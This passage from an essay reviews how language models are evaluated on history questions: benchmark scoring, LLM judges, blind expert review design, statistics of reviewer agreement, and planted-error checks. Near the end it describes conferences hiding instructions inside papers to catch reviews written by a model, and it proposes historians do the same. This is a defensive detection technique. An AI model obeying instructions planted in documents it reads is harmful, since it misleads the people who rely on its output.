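If the result is negative, the score is zero. A definition is worth two points, a fact three, an argument from evidence four and an account of scholars' views five. An invented source costs five points and a wrongly converted date costs three. Here is an invented example:

| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
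| Defines the institution | 2 | 2 |
| Gives six facts about how it worked (three points each) | 18 | 9 |
| Supports a conclusion with a historical example | 4 | 0 |
| Presents scholars' views | 5 | 0 |
| Penalty for giving the wrong year for an event | | −3 |
| Total | 29 | 8 |

The answer scored 8/29, or 28%, about the same as the best model's average. It contains only one mistake, and most of the points it lost were for omissions. A passage on scholars' views would have raised the score to 45%.

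The published scores also seem to reflect omissions. With the standard prompt, Qwen3-235B-Thinking came first with 28.1, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 26.9 and Gemini 3 Pro with 26.7, though a more detailed table in the paper lists Gemini at 29.3. Another prompt instructed the models to break the question down into what, why, when, who, where and how, and to list competing views where historians disagree. With that prompt, Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 22.8 to 36.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 13.0 to 26.0. The prompt supplied no information about the examinations, so these models must have known a good deal that they left out of their answers to the standard prompt.

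Extended thinking made less difference. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored almost the same with and without it, while GPT-5.2 improved from 11.1 to 14.1. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) states that reasoning models "remain largely untested" in history and that no study systematically compares answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. ProHist-Bench's comparison is a first step, and its result isn't surprising if most of the points are for remembering facts.

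Models did much better on the essays, where Qwen3-Max scored 87. The essays had to follow the "eight-legged" form, with its prescribed sequence of opening parts, and avoid characters in emperors' names. The penalty for using one was 60 points. The best models were evidently better at following strict, well-documented rules than at covering everything a historian expects in an explanation.

### Historians with and without books

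About 20 history professors and doctoral students provided a human comparison. The model scores in that comparison differ from those in the main results, so they are comparable only with the historians' scores beside them.

| | Definitions | Facts | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historians without books | 35 | 22 | 31 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 31.2 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.6 | 39.6 | 27.3 | 34.2 |
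| Historians with books | 74 | 52 | 56 | 60.7 |

Historians working from memory also scored below 30, so a score in that range isn't clearly a failure. They averaged only 61 even with books, which makes 100 an unrealistic target.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* concludes that models are better seen as assistants than as autonomous scholars, based on the gap between the models and the historians with books. That may have been true of these models, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the historians could look things up and the models couldn't. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the models passages from Chinese Wikipedia. Most models scored higher than with the standard prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 rose from 26.9 to 31.0, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve. Wikipedia is a poor substitute for the specialist works a historian of the examinations would consult.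 A fairer test would give the historians and the models the same library and the same amount of time.

### Few points for disagreement

Criteria for more advanced skills carry more weight, but there are so many criteria for facts that they dominate the score. The table covers the 360 non-essay questions and assumes that each criterion carries the standard weight for its category.

| Category | Criteria | Points each | Share of all points |
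|---|---|---|---|
| Organizing facts | 6,452 | 3 | 61.6% |
| Academic expression | 1,167 | 5 | 18.6% |
| Reasoning from evidence | 732 | 4 | 9.3% |
| Defining concepts | 1,002 | 2 | 6.4% |
| Historical comparison | 173 | 3 | 1.7% |
| Integrating viewpoints | 97 | 5 | 1.5% |
| Overall evaluation | 315 | 1 | 1.0% |

With the essays included, facts account for 59% of all the criteria and viewpoints for 0.9%. A model could ignore every disagreement among historians and lose less than two points out of 100.

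The row for academic expression may be wrong. The published success rates in that category are all multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that it has 11 criteria instead of 1,167. If so, facts account for about three-quarters of the points, and viewpoints still account for less than 2%.

The models did badly on the viewpoint criteria. The best model, GLM-4.6, met 23% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro met 12%. With only 97 criteria, the 95% confidence intervals are about 16% to 32% and 7% to 20%, which overlap, so the order of these two isn't certain.

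The paper takes the low rates as a sign that models can't resolve conflicting historical records. But the category is defined as presenting current scholarship and connecting different scholars' views, which is a different skill. One five-point criterion requires the answer to mention the historian Naitō Konan's theory that the examinations changed fundamentally between the Tang and Song dynasties. A model could earn those points by recalling the theory without weighing any evidence for it, or miss them because it analyzed the change well but didn't name Naitō.

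The historians discarded questions that were too easy, too subjective, or so contested that they couldn't define stable criteria from the chosen sources. The paper doesn't give the number removed for each reason. For the questions they kept on unsettled issues, the reference answers list several views.

Dropping the most contested questions from ProHist-Bench was reasonable, because scores on them would have depended heavily on which historian wrote the criteria. But without them, we can learn little from the benchmark about how a model would handle a dispute like the one over the Great Fear. HistBench has the same limitation because each of its questions needs one correct answer. Both benchmarks address sparse ground truth by paying experts to write more answers, but they mostly avoid contested ground truth.

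### The model that marked the answers

Historians would have needed a very long time to mark 18 models against thousands of criteria by hand, so the researchers used a model as the judge. They compared six candidates' marks with historians' marks on 50 sampled answers and chose DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest average correlation with the historians, 0.77.

Correlation shows whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, which isn't the same as whether they agree. If a judge gave every answer exactly 20 points more than a historian did, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The same thing can happen with individual criteria. Suppose a historian checks 100 equally weighted criteria and decides that an answer meets 30 of them. Two imaginary judges mark the same answer:

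| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Met, according to both historian and judge | 25 | 30 |
| Met, according to the judge only | 5 | 12 |
| Met, according to the historian only | 5 | 0 |
| Score (the historian's is 30) | 30 | 42 |
| Correlation with the historian | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Judge B has the slightly higher correlation but inflates the score by 12 points. If it did this for every model, their ranking might still be right, but comparing them with historians would be valid only if it inflated the historians' scores equally. If it inflated mainly the scores of long, fluent answers, the ranking would be wrong too. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* doesn't report the useful figures, which are the share of criteria on which judge and historian agree, preferably corrected for chance, and the judge's average error for each model.

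A correlation of 0.77 from 50 answers is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.63 to 0.86. It is probably slightly too high, because it was the best of six. A judge's scores can also correlate well with historians' scores if the judge separates very bad answers from decent ones. Llama 4 Scout scored 2.7 and the top four models all scored between 26.7 and 28.1, so a judge that could separate Scout from the top four might still be unable to rank those four.

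DeepSeek-R1 was both the marker and a contestant, and its May 2025 version came second. A model may give higher marks to answers written in its own style. Marking against specific criteria leaves less room for this bias than marking on overall impression, but R1 led third place by only 0.14 points, so even a small bias could have affected its rank. The researchers could check for bias by having another developer's model mark the same answers, or by comparing R1's marks with historians' marks separately for each contestant.

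### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Some of the best evidence on model judges comes from philosophy, which has even fewer settled answers than history. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that experts who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about the quality of an argument. The dataset has 951 objections on subjects including ethics, politics and decision theory, each presented after a short text defending the position it challenges. Experts rate how central the objection is to the position, how strong, correct and clear it is, and how good it is overall. A model judge then rates the same objection.

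One item concerns an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the strength of this objection at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, presumably because a report of what someone believes is a factual statement whatever the belief is about. Claude Opus 4, a leading model in mid-2025, gave it 0.9 and wrote a confident explanation calling it a strong point.

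The model seems to have accepted the objection because it sounds like something a philosopher would say. A model marking history could easily make the same mistake with a remark that a source is biased. Cooper and colleagues found that more capable models generally judged arguments better, but extended reasoning didn't usually help.

The results depend heavily on a few people's judgment. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 objections and reconsidered her largest disagreements with the strongest model judges. This review catches mistakes, but it can also pull the reference ratings toward the models' opinions. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes a later version with 1,461 arguments. Four to six people independently rated around 50 of them. The creators estimate from these ratings that no judge's correlation with the experts could be much higher than 0.85.

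R1's 0.77 looks fairly good compared with that ceiling, but the figures come from very different tasks. Several historians would have to mark the same answers independently to find the ceiling for ProHist-Bench.

Better judges won't help if the criteria are poor. Trzoss and colleagues marked models' essays for the Polish high school history exam with the official scheme, and a trained examiner cross-checked the results. Some topics asked students to assess a claim they were supposed to reject, at least in part, such as the claim that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the 17th century. GPT-5.4 argued for such claims in two-thirds of its essays. But essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right side.

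An examiner might defend this, since a student can argue well for a mistaken view. But a researcher who wants to know whether the wars caused the decline needs a criterion that depends on the evidence for and against that claim.

### Do scores collapse on harder tests?

In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compares five history benchmarks and finds that scores drop sharply from contaminated to clean data, from Western to global history, and from multiple choice to open-ended answers. Hutchinson concludes that models excel at recognizing patterns, but even frontier models still cannot reason historically.

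The patterns are plausible, and ProHist-Bench seems to fit the last one. The Polish exam doesn't.

| Test | Form of answer | Newest models tested | Best single-attempt score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiST-LLM | Four choices | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 | 46% |
| HistBench | Mostly short, exact answers | o3, o4-mini | 32% |
| ProHist-Bench, standard prompt | Open-ended answers | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | 28% |
| Polish exam | Mostly written answers, with essays | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% |

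Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% on the Polish exam and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the average student scored 44.1%. These results show that models can score well on an exam with open-ended answers. But the exam is for high school students, so the results aren't evidence that the models reason like historians.

These tests differ in almost everything, including subject, difficulty, language and the models tested. A tester would have to give the same model the same questions in both formats to measure the effect of the answer format, and could measure contamination by writing new questions as difficult as the published ones. Trzoss and colleagues can't rule out contamination, because the exam papers and answers are online. Models scored zero more often on the short questions from 2025 (11.3%) than on those from 2023 (6.9%) or 2024 (5.9%). Less of the 2025 paper may have been in their training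 data, or the paper may have been harder.

The regional gap may also depend on the model. Six of the eight models that Trzoss and colleagues tested scored 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history, but for the top two the difference was negligible. If that holds for other countries, better models are closing at least part of the gap.

The conclusion about reasoning in Hutchinson's paper, accepted in January 2026, now looks too strong. Gemini 3 Pro had already transcribed Humphries's private pages with a character error rate below 2%, which showed that a model could do well on clean data, at least in reading. In the fall of 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's work on the 1808 sketchbook required much more than recognizing a familiar pattern.

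Even so, Hutchinson's patterns may well persist in a weaker form, with new models doing well on both familiar and unfamiliar material but still somewhat worse on unfamiliar material. Testing this would require running late-2026 models on the old benchmarks and on fresh questions of the same kind.

### When a benchmark is the right tool

Benchmarks are most useful for choosing a model for a well-defined task. On one RISE task, correcting data from an 18th-century English-language newspaper page, the top five runs scored between 98.58 and 98.71. Claude Opus 5.5 produced one of these, but another of its runs from the same week scored 96.54. The leading models' scores therefore differ much less than the scores of these two runs of the same model. A project with similar material could reasonably choose among the leading models by price.

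Hindermann and colleagues report that no single model performs best on all their tasks. They also see a key benefit in making a project's standards explicit. A team that has to write down what counts as a correct date may find that its members disagree.

Benchmarks are also good for detecting change. If a model's score on a fixed set of court records drops after an update, historians who use the model know to look for the cause. This works best when the people running the benchmark save each answer, as AIMS Lab does for HiST-LLM, because the average can stay the same while the model improves on one region and gets worse on another.

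A benchmark score is much less useful for deciding whether a particular answer is right. A model that gets 97% on an exam can still be wrong about who drew a sketchbook, and that question may be much harder than anything on the exam. A score is also weak evidence of how a newer model will perform, or how any model will handle an archive whose records look nothing like the test material. A historian working with such an archive would learn more from testing a model on 50 of their own documents than from knowing it scored one point higher on ProHist-Bench.

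Contested questions are harder to include, but Cooper and colleagues' approach suggests a way. Historians who disagree about the Great Fear could each propose criteria for a good argument about it, and the benchmark could keep only those that both sides accept. They might agree to credit answers that separate records made in 1789 from later recollections, present the strongest evidence on each side, and name a finding that would count against their own conclusion. A model that met these criteria could then earn full marks whichever side it took.

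## Running a blind expert review

No list of criteria covers everything that makes a historical argument good, so experts also have to read the whole answer and judge it. In a blind review, they do this without knowing whether a model or a person wrote it.

Hiding the author matters because labels change how readers judge a text. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), 556 people compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. Readers tended to favor whichever version was labeled human, and 13 AI models showed the same bias even more strongly. A historian excited about a new model could have the opposite bias.

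Historians have mostly tested models without blinding. Humphries and Breen, for example, knew which model had written each answer they judged. *Chronos* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for historians, argues that expert historians must judge historical research qualitatively, but few humanities scholars have done this blind. In *ChatGPT versus human essayists* (2024), Revell, Yeadon and colleagues had markers grade essays on Old English poetry. The AI essays averaged 60.46, and those by first-year Oxford students averaged 63.57. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), Grigorian and Yaghoobian asked two humanities scholars to separate genuine Victorian excerpts from machine-written ones, and each mistook about 40% of the genuine ones for machine text. No published study seems to have had historians blindly compare a model's argument with a colleague's when both were based on the same archival documents.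 The best guidance on doing this comes from other fields.

### Questions and human answers

Organizers first need questions that the reviewers are competent to judge. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 natural language processing researchers each wrote one research idea on a topic they chose from a list of seven. For each human idea, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one on the same topic. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, all on topics they had chosen.

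Historians specialize more narrowly than these topics, by period, language, script and type of record. Reviewers can give better-informed verdicts on narrow questions, but only a few people may be qualified, and they may recognize a colleague's argument. Si and colleagues never gave reviewers ideas from the reviewers' own institutions. Historians could also avoid questions that the human author has already spoken or published on.

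The human answers need as much care as the model's, because a weak human comparison can make a model look better than it is. In one comparison of research ideas, reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, at 5.64 against 4.84 out of 10. But the researchers spent only about five and a half hours on the task, and 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot. On average, they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI system had drafted 4,000 candidates per topic and ranked them. The result therefore shows that the system's best ideas seemed more novel than the researchers' ordinary ones.

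*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 draft papers with reviews by well-paid, carefully chosen experts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the human review they received as high or very high quality. Some of the papers were purely qualitative, so the task was fairly close to criticizing a historian's argument.

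Suppose the question is why an Albany merchant failed, and the sources are 40 letters, ledger pages and court papers. The historian and the model should get the same 40 documents, and the organizers should state how long the historian had. A two-day limit makes the comparison affordable, but it favors the model, since historians usually spend months on such a question. Without a limit, nobody can say how much human work the model matched. Access to books also matters, as historians' scores on ProHist-Bench showed.

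King and Worthington dealt with access by running the model under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions, with no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a purpose-built prompt and made about 12 web searches per review. The matched condition is better for comparing judgment, while the tuned one is closer to how people would use the model. A history review could include both, provided the historian may also search in the tuned condition.

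### Making the answers look alike

If one answer has 15 footnotes and the other has links, reviewers can tell who wrote which. The organizers should set a word limit, use one citation style, and remove file metadata and any remarks that might identify the author.

A shared template doesn't ensure that AI and human texts are similar in length. Si and colleagues gave both sides the same template, and the AI ideas were still 32% longer (1,186 words against 902). *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays* (2024) describes a closer match, with averages of 287 and 284 words.

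Layout can also affect the verdict. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared models' work with that of people in their own occupation, and they often praised Claude Opus 4.1 for its formatting and slides. According to The Decoder (2025), models could gain points for neat presentation even when the content was no better, and this advantage disappeared in plain text.

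Wording is harder to deal with. Si and colleagues had a model rewrite all the human and AI ideas in one style, and Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, expert judges then told human ideas from AI ideas correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

Rewriting can change a historical argument. If "the merchant may have owed money in Boston" becomes "the merchant owed money in Boston," the claim is different. A rewriting model might also modernize the spelling in a quotation. Organizers can lock the quotations and ask the historian to approve the edited version of their text. Nobody can give that approval for the model being evaluated, so a second person should compare its edited text with the original line by line.

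Raw output is better for testing whether a historian would find the model's answer useful unedited, while edited output is better for comparing the reasoning. An easy compromise is to edit everything but also show some reviewers the originals, which shows how much style affects the result. King and Worthington did something similar when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether an AI judge was favoring that style.

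### Reading with the documents open

Evaluations often leave out experts. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) cites an overview of studies in which people evaluated machine-written text, and only 28% of those studies used specialists in the subject. Generalists are easier to find, and they can judge whether an argument is clear, but their preferences may differ from those of specialists. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected blind judgments of literary prose from 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred human writing, while the others rated the AI's writing quality higher. If an answer about a merchant's debts confuses New York pounds with sterling, probably only a specialist will notice.

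Reviewers also need the documents themselves, both scans and transcriptions. Graders for *GDPval* received the original request and its reference files, and took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. Reviewers of the research ideas spent 32 minutes on each.

Each answer should appear first for half of the reviewers, assigned at random. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), evaluators read one AI text and one human text, apparently always with the AI text first. About 54% preferred the human text and 25% the AI text, but the order could explain some of that gap. The evaluators who thought the AI text was at least as good had mistaken its fabricated evidence for real research data.

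Specialists can get through many more answers by reading quickly, but a quick reading mostly measures how convincing an answer sounds. The best evidence of the difference comes from *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a follow-up to the research-ideas study. For this follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, which took 103 hours on average. Then 58 experts reviewed the resulting papers and code, again without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed the idea.

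| Overall score, 1–10 | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| As proposals | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| As finished projects | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost about two points and the human ideas lost 0.6, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The AI ideas had looked better mainly because nobody had tried them yet. The model that generated them dates from mid-2024, so newer models may have a smaller gap, but the design still works. In archival history, the equivalent of carrying out an idea is ordering the files it depends on.

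Reviewers could score a historical argument twice, once after reading it and again after checking, say, ten of its claims against the documents. If the model's scores fall much further than the historian's after the check, the model's fluent writing had made weak evidence hard to notice.

### Preferences or marks

A reviewer can choose the better of two answers or give each one a mark. Choosing is easier because the reviewer doesn't have to decide what a 6 means, and strict and lenient reviewers can still make the same choice. But a preference doesn't show whether both answers were excellent or both were useless.

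*GDPval* covers 44 occupations and used expert preferences. Experts ranked unlabeled work on a set of 220 tasks that had taken professionals nearly seven hours each on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human work. The human work was better in the other 52.4%, so the human experts were still ahead. Because ties count as successes, a win-or-tie rate of 50% would not mean the two sides were equal. If a third of comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, both sides would have a rate of 67%.

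Marks show how poor a losing answer was, which preferences alone do not. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to grade GPT-5's losing work by severity, the most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A win rate counts both kinds of loss the same, but a historian would care a great deal which was more common.

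Collecting both makes sense, with marks first. Reviewers should mark accuracy, use of evidence, argument and originality separately, because otherwise they tend to let one impression decide everything. In the 2024 ideas study, the overall score correlated strongly with how exciting reviewers found an idea (0.85) and hardly at all with its feasibility (0.10).

- Accuracy needs a count of claims checked and claims found wrong.
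- Use of evidence covers whether the cited documents support the conclusion and whether the answer deals with those that don't.
- Argument covers whether the conclusion follows if the facts are right.
- Originality requires knowledge of what historians have already written, so the reviewer should name the closest published work. In the ideas study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why an idea wasn't new.

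An original claim that fails the accuracy check shouldn't earn credit for originality, or a model could do well by making things up.

The 2026 successors to *GDPval* mostly replaced the human expert judges with models. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes a version by the testing company Artificial Analysis that gives each model a chess-style Elo rating. Human experts' work is rated about 1,000 on this scale, so a model rated 1,200 should win about 76% of its comparisons with that work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a small Gemini model as a blind judge and balanced the positions of the two answers. Three candidate judges agreed 72% to 77% of the time. Using a model as the judge is far cheaper than paying professionals, but it measures a model's prediction of what an expert would prefer.

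### Did the blinding hold?

Reviewers may still be able to tell who wrote a response after names are removed. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Organizers can check whether the blinding worked by asking reviewers to guess who wrote each response.

Reviewers should guess whether a historian or a model wrote each answer only after marking it, as the markers of the physics essays did, because asking earlier encourages them to mark based on who they suspect wrote it. The physics markers chose from four options, from "Definitely AI" to "Definitely Human", which showed how confident they were. Including some pairs by two historians or two models also helps, because reviewers then can't assume that each pair contains one answer by a historian and one by a model.

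Reviewers vary widely in how well they can guess whether AI wrote a piece of work. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on this question, includes one in which 63 university lecturers did only slightly better than chance on academic German. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four physicists did much better on research proposals.

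| Texts | Who guessed | AI texts identified | Human texts identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic German | 63 lecturers | 57% | 64% |
| Physics proposals | 4 physicists | 79% | 72% |

The physicists were right about 75% of the time overall, as we would expect if they recognized the author of half the proposals and guessed on the rest. Suppose historians recognized the author in half of their pairs, and recognition made them 20 percentage points less likely to choose the model in those pairs. If they would have split evenly when fully blind, the model's share would fall from 50% to 40%, and a tie would look like a clear human win.

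The size of that penalty is an assumption here, but suspecting that AI wrote a text does seem to affect how readers judge it. In a study reported in Yale Daily News' *Readers can’t accurately distinguish between AI and human essays, researchers find* (2024), readers typically rated the AI essays higher for composition and structure, but they were less likely to rank an essay among the best if they believed AI had written it.

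Reviewers can correctly guess which answers came from the model even when the blinding worked. If the model's answers are worse, a reviewer who assumes that bad work comes from AI will often be right without noticing anything about the style. Organizers should therefore ask for the reason behind each guess. "Too many dashes" means that the blinding failed, while "cites a letter that says the opposite" is a judgment of quality. Organizers can also check whether the result changes when they count only the reviewers who guessed wrong or weren't sure.

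A model judge is probably harder to blind than a person. In the physics study, two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, correctly identified every proposal's author.

Reviewers should also hand in their reasons before they learn who wrote what. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes professional writers who learned they had chosen the AI's text over a person's. Some then questioned the standards they had used. They may have been right to, but reasons collected after the reveal can't explain the original choice.

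### How many pairs

Suppose specialists prefer the model's answer 60% of the time. To tell that apart from an even split, a review needs about 194 independent pairs. With that number, it would detect the difference in four out of five attempts (80% power), using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The formula, for a true preference p, is:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

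For p = 0.6, this is (1.392 / 0.1)², or 194.

| True preference | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Ties add to these numbers. If reviewers can't choose in a fifth of the pairs, 194 clear choices require 243 pairs.

The judgments also have to be independent, and they usually aren't, because a reviewer's tastes affect all of their choices. The standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per reviewer and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's choices are. If each reviewer judges ten pairs and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, which raises the required sample from 194 judgments to 369 and calls for 37 reviewers. Ten reviewers could never be enough, because however many pairs they judged, their verdicts would be worth at most 10/0.1, or 100, independent ones.

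Having several reviewers judge the same question creates a similar problem, because their reviews are mostly evidence about that one question. In the follow-up to the ideas study, the human projects scored significantly higher overall when Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately (p = 0.01). When they averaged the reviews of each project and counted 43 projects, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.175). The second test was also stricter because it allowed for a difference in either direction, but that alone doesn't explain the change.

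King and Worthington also asked former journal editors to judge a sample of their pairs blind. 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026) reports that three editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. If the choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval for how often these editors prefer the AI review is about 69% to 96%. If each editor judged ten pairs, each must have picked the AI review at least six times, so the result doesn't depend on one editor. This is strong evidence about these editors, but three people are too few to show how much editors in general differ.

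A history review with 194 questions would require 194 commissioned human answers. Reading one pair of answers per question would take about 350 hours at the pace of the *GDPval* graders. A first study with 50 questions is much more realistic, but it could reliably detect only a preference of about 70% or more. Finding no significant difference wouldn't show that the model was as good as the historians.

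### AI papers in peer review

Academic peer review already uses experts who often don't know the author, so some researchers have submitted AI-written papers to it. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, sent three to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Their system, The AI Scientist, had produced the ideas, experiments and text. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier report on the experiment, reports that the reviewers knew some submissions might be AI-generated, though not which, and could decline to review them.

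One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organizers said they would probably have accepted it. The researchers withdrew it, as they had arranged beforehand. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

This was an important first, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, three papers of average quality would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and about two would have been accepted on average. The researchers also hand-picked the most promising results at each stage. Their own reviewers thought one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the case is better evidence about how to run such a test than about what AI can do in late 2026.

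林 (2026), in *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題*, describes a less formal test from October. The journalist Benjamin Skuse had free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini write a paper about an optics study that never took place. He also had an automated research system called FARS carry out a real computational study and write it up. An editor at the journal IEEE Access checked both papers by arrangement, so her review wasn't blind. One screening program flagged 12 invented citations in the first paper. The second had no invented citations, but it relied heavily on preprints, and the editor noticed meaningless chart labels that the software had missed. The journal wouldn't have sent either paper to reviewers.

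One advantage of peer review is that reviewers are doing their normal job. But the organizers can't choose the questions or match the human papers, and reviewers may not check much. The chairs of a track for argumentative papers at another conference, NeurIPS (2026), complain that AI-generated text is often "slick" and that submitting it leaves reviewers to verify it. History journals would have the same problem, and their reviewers may also be unable to see the archival file.

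### Planting errors to test the reviewers

If reviewers find no errors in an answer, the answer may have none, or the reviewers may not have looked for them. Organizers can check whether reviewers are looking by planting errors and counting how many they catch. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the organizers of the AAAI-26 conference tested an AI reviewing system by inserting errors into published papers. Historians could do the same with human reviewers.

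The errors should differ in what it takes to find them. For the Albany merchant, they might be:

| Planted error | What a reviewer must do to catch it |
|---|---|
| The merchant dies in 1761 and signs a letter in 1763 | Read the answer carefully |
| A quotation has "I cannot pay" where the letter has "I can now pay" | Open the scan |
| A cited court file concerns the merchant's cousin | Open the file and identify the person |
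| The answer treats New York pounds as sterling | Know the period |

A reviewer who catches the contradictory dates but misses the altered quotation probably hasn't opened the documents. One who catches everything except the currency error may be working outside their specialism.

Planted errors can also correct the main comparison for bias when errors are harder to spot in one group's answers. Suppose the organizers plant 100 errors in historians' answers and 100 in models' answers, and reviewers catch 70 of the first set and 45 of the second. The reviewers also report 21 real errors by historians and 18 by models. If they caught real errors at the same rates as planted ones, the historians made about 30 (21/0.70) and the models about 40 (18/0.45), so the models were less accurate despite having fewer reported errors. With only 20 planted errors on each side, a gap this wide in catch rates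 could easily be due to chance.

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. A historian who didn't design the study could model the planted errors on mistakes from earlier answers. The altered answers should stay out of the main comparison, because the planted errors would lower their marks. Reviewers should know in advance that some answers contain deliberate errors. The warning may make them more careful than usual, but specialists who feel tricked are unlikely to help again.

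Another kind of trap catches reviewers who hand the work to a model. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by the detection company Pangram Labs that AI wrote about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 in full. Another conference, ICML, hid instructions in the papers it sent out so that it could detect reviews written by a model. It rejected 497 papers because an author had broken the no-AI rule while reviewing, according to Newser's *AI Conference Balks at Nearly 500 Papers for Improper AI Use* (2026). Historians who run a blind review could also hide instructions in the packet, or ask each reviewer for a short phone call about one document in it.

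## Telling reviewer error from scholarly disagreement

Careful reviewers can still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose a model writes that sugar prices ruined the Albany merchant, and two specialists judge the claim blind, using the same documents. If one accepts it and the other rejects it, the evaluators have to find out why before they count the claim for or against the model.

| Possible cause | How to recognize it | What to do |
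|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A reviewer changes the verdict after rereading the same page | Correct the verdict |
| Different standards | They agree on the facts but not on how much proof "ruined" requires | Define the criterion and ask again |
| Different knowledge | One of them knows a document or a trade custom that the other doesn't | Share it and ask again |
| Evidence that supports more than one reading | They know the same evidence, apply the same criterion and still differ | Record the dispute |

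Only the last cause makes the question contested. The other three are problems with the review, and organizers can often fix them.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who accept nearly everything will usually agree, even if neither of them has opened the documents. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the two specialists judge 100 claims. Both accept 70, both reject 10, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80% of the claims. But each accepts 80 claims, so by chance they would both accept 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Expected agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

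Kappa can be misleadingly low when almost all the verdicts are the same. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians rated how reasonable GPT-5.2's labels for 80 health queries were. They gave identical ratings 83–87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.00 to 0.18 because both approved of nearly every label. The same would happen if two historians both accepted 90 of 100 claims and disagreed on the other ten, with each accepting five. They would agree on 90% of the claims, but chance would give 90.5%, so kappa would be slightly below zero. The test would have too few bad claims to show whether they could recognize one, so the low kappa wouldn't show that they were guessing. Adding claims with known errors would help, and organizers should publish the counts for all four combinations of verdicts along with kappa.

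Cohen's kappa is for two reviewers who sort the same items into categories. Krippendorff's alpha is a better choice when there are more reviewers, when some of them have skipped items, or when they give marks:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For marks, the usual version squares the differences, so a 2 against a 7 counts 25 times as much as a 6 against a 7. A panel of eight historians who each read a different half of the answers would need alpha. On the 100 claims above, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa.

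### How often experts agree

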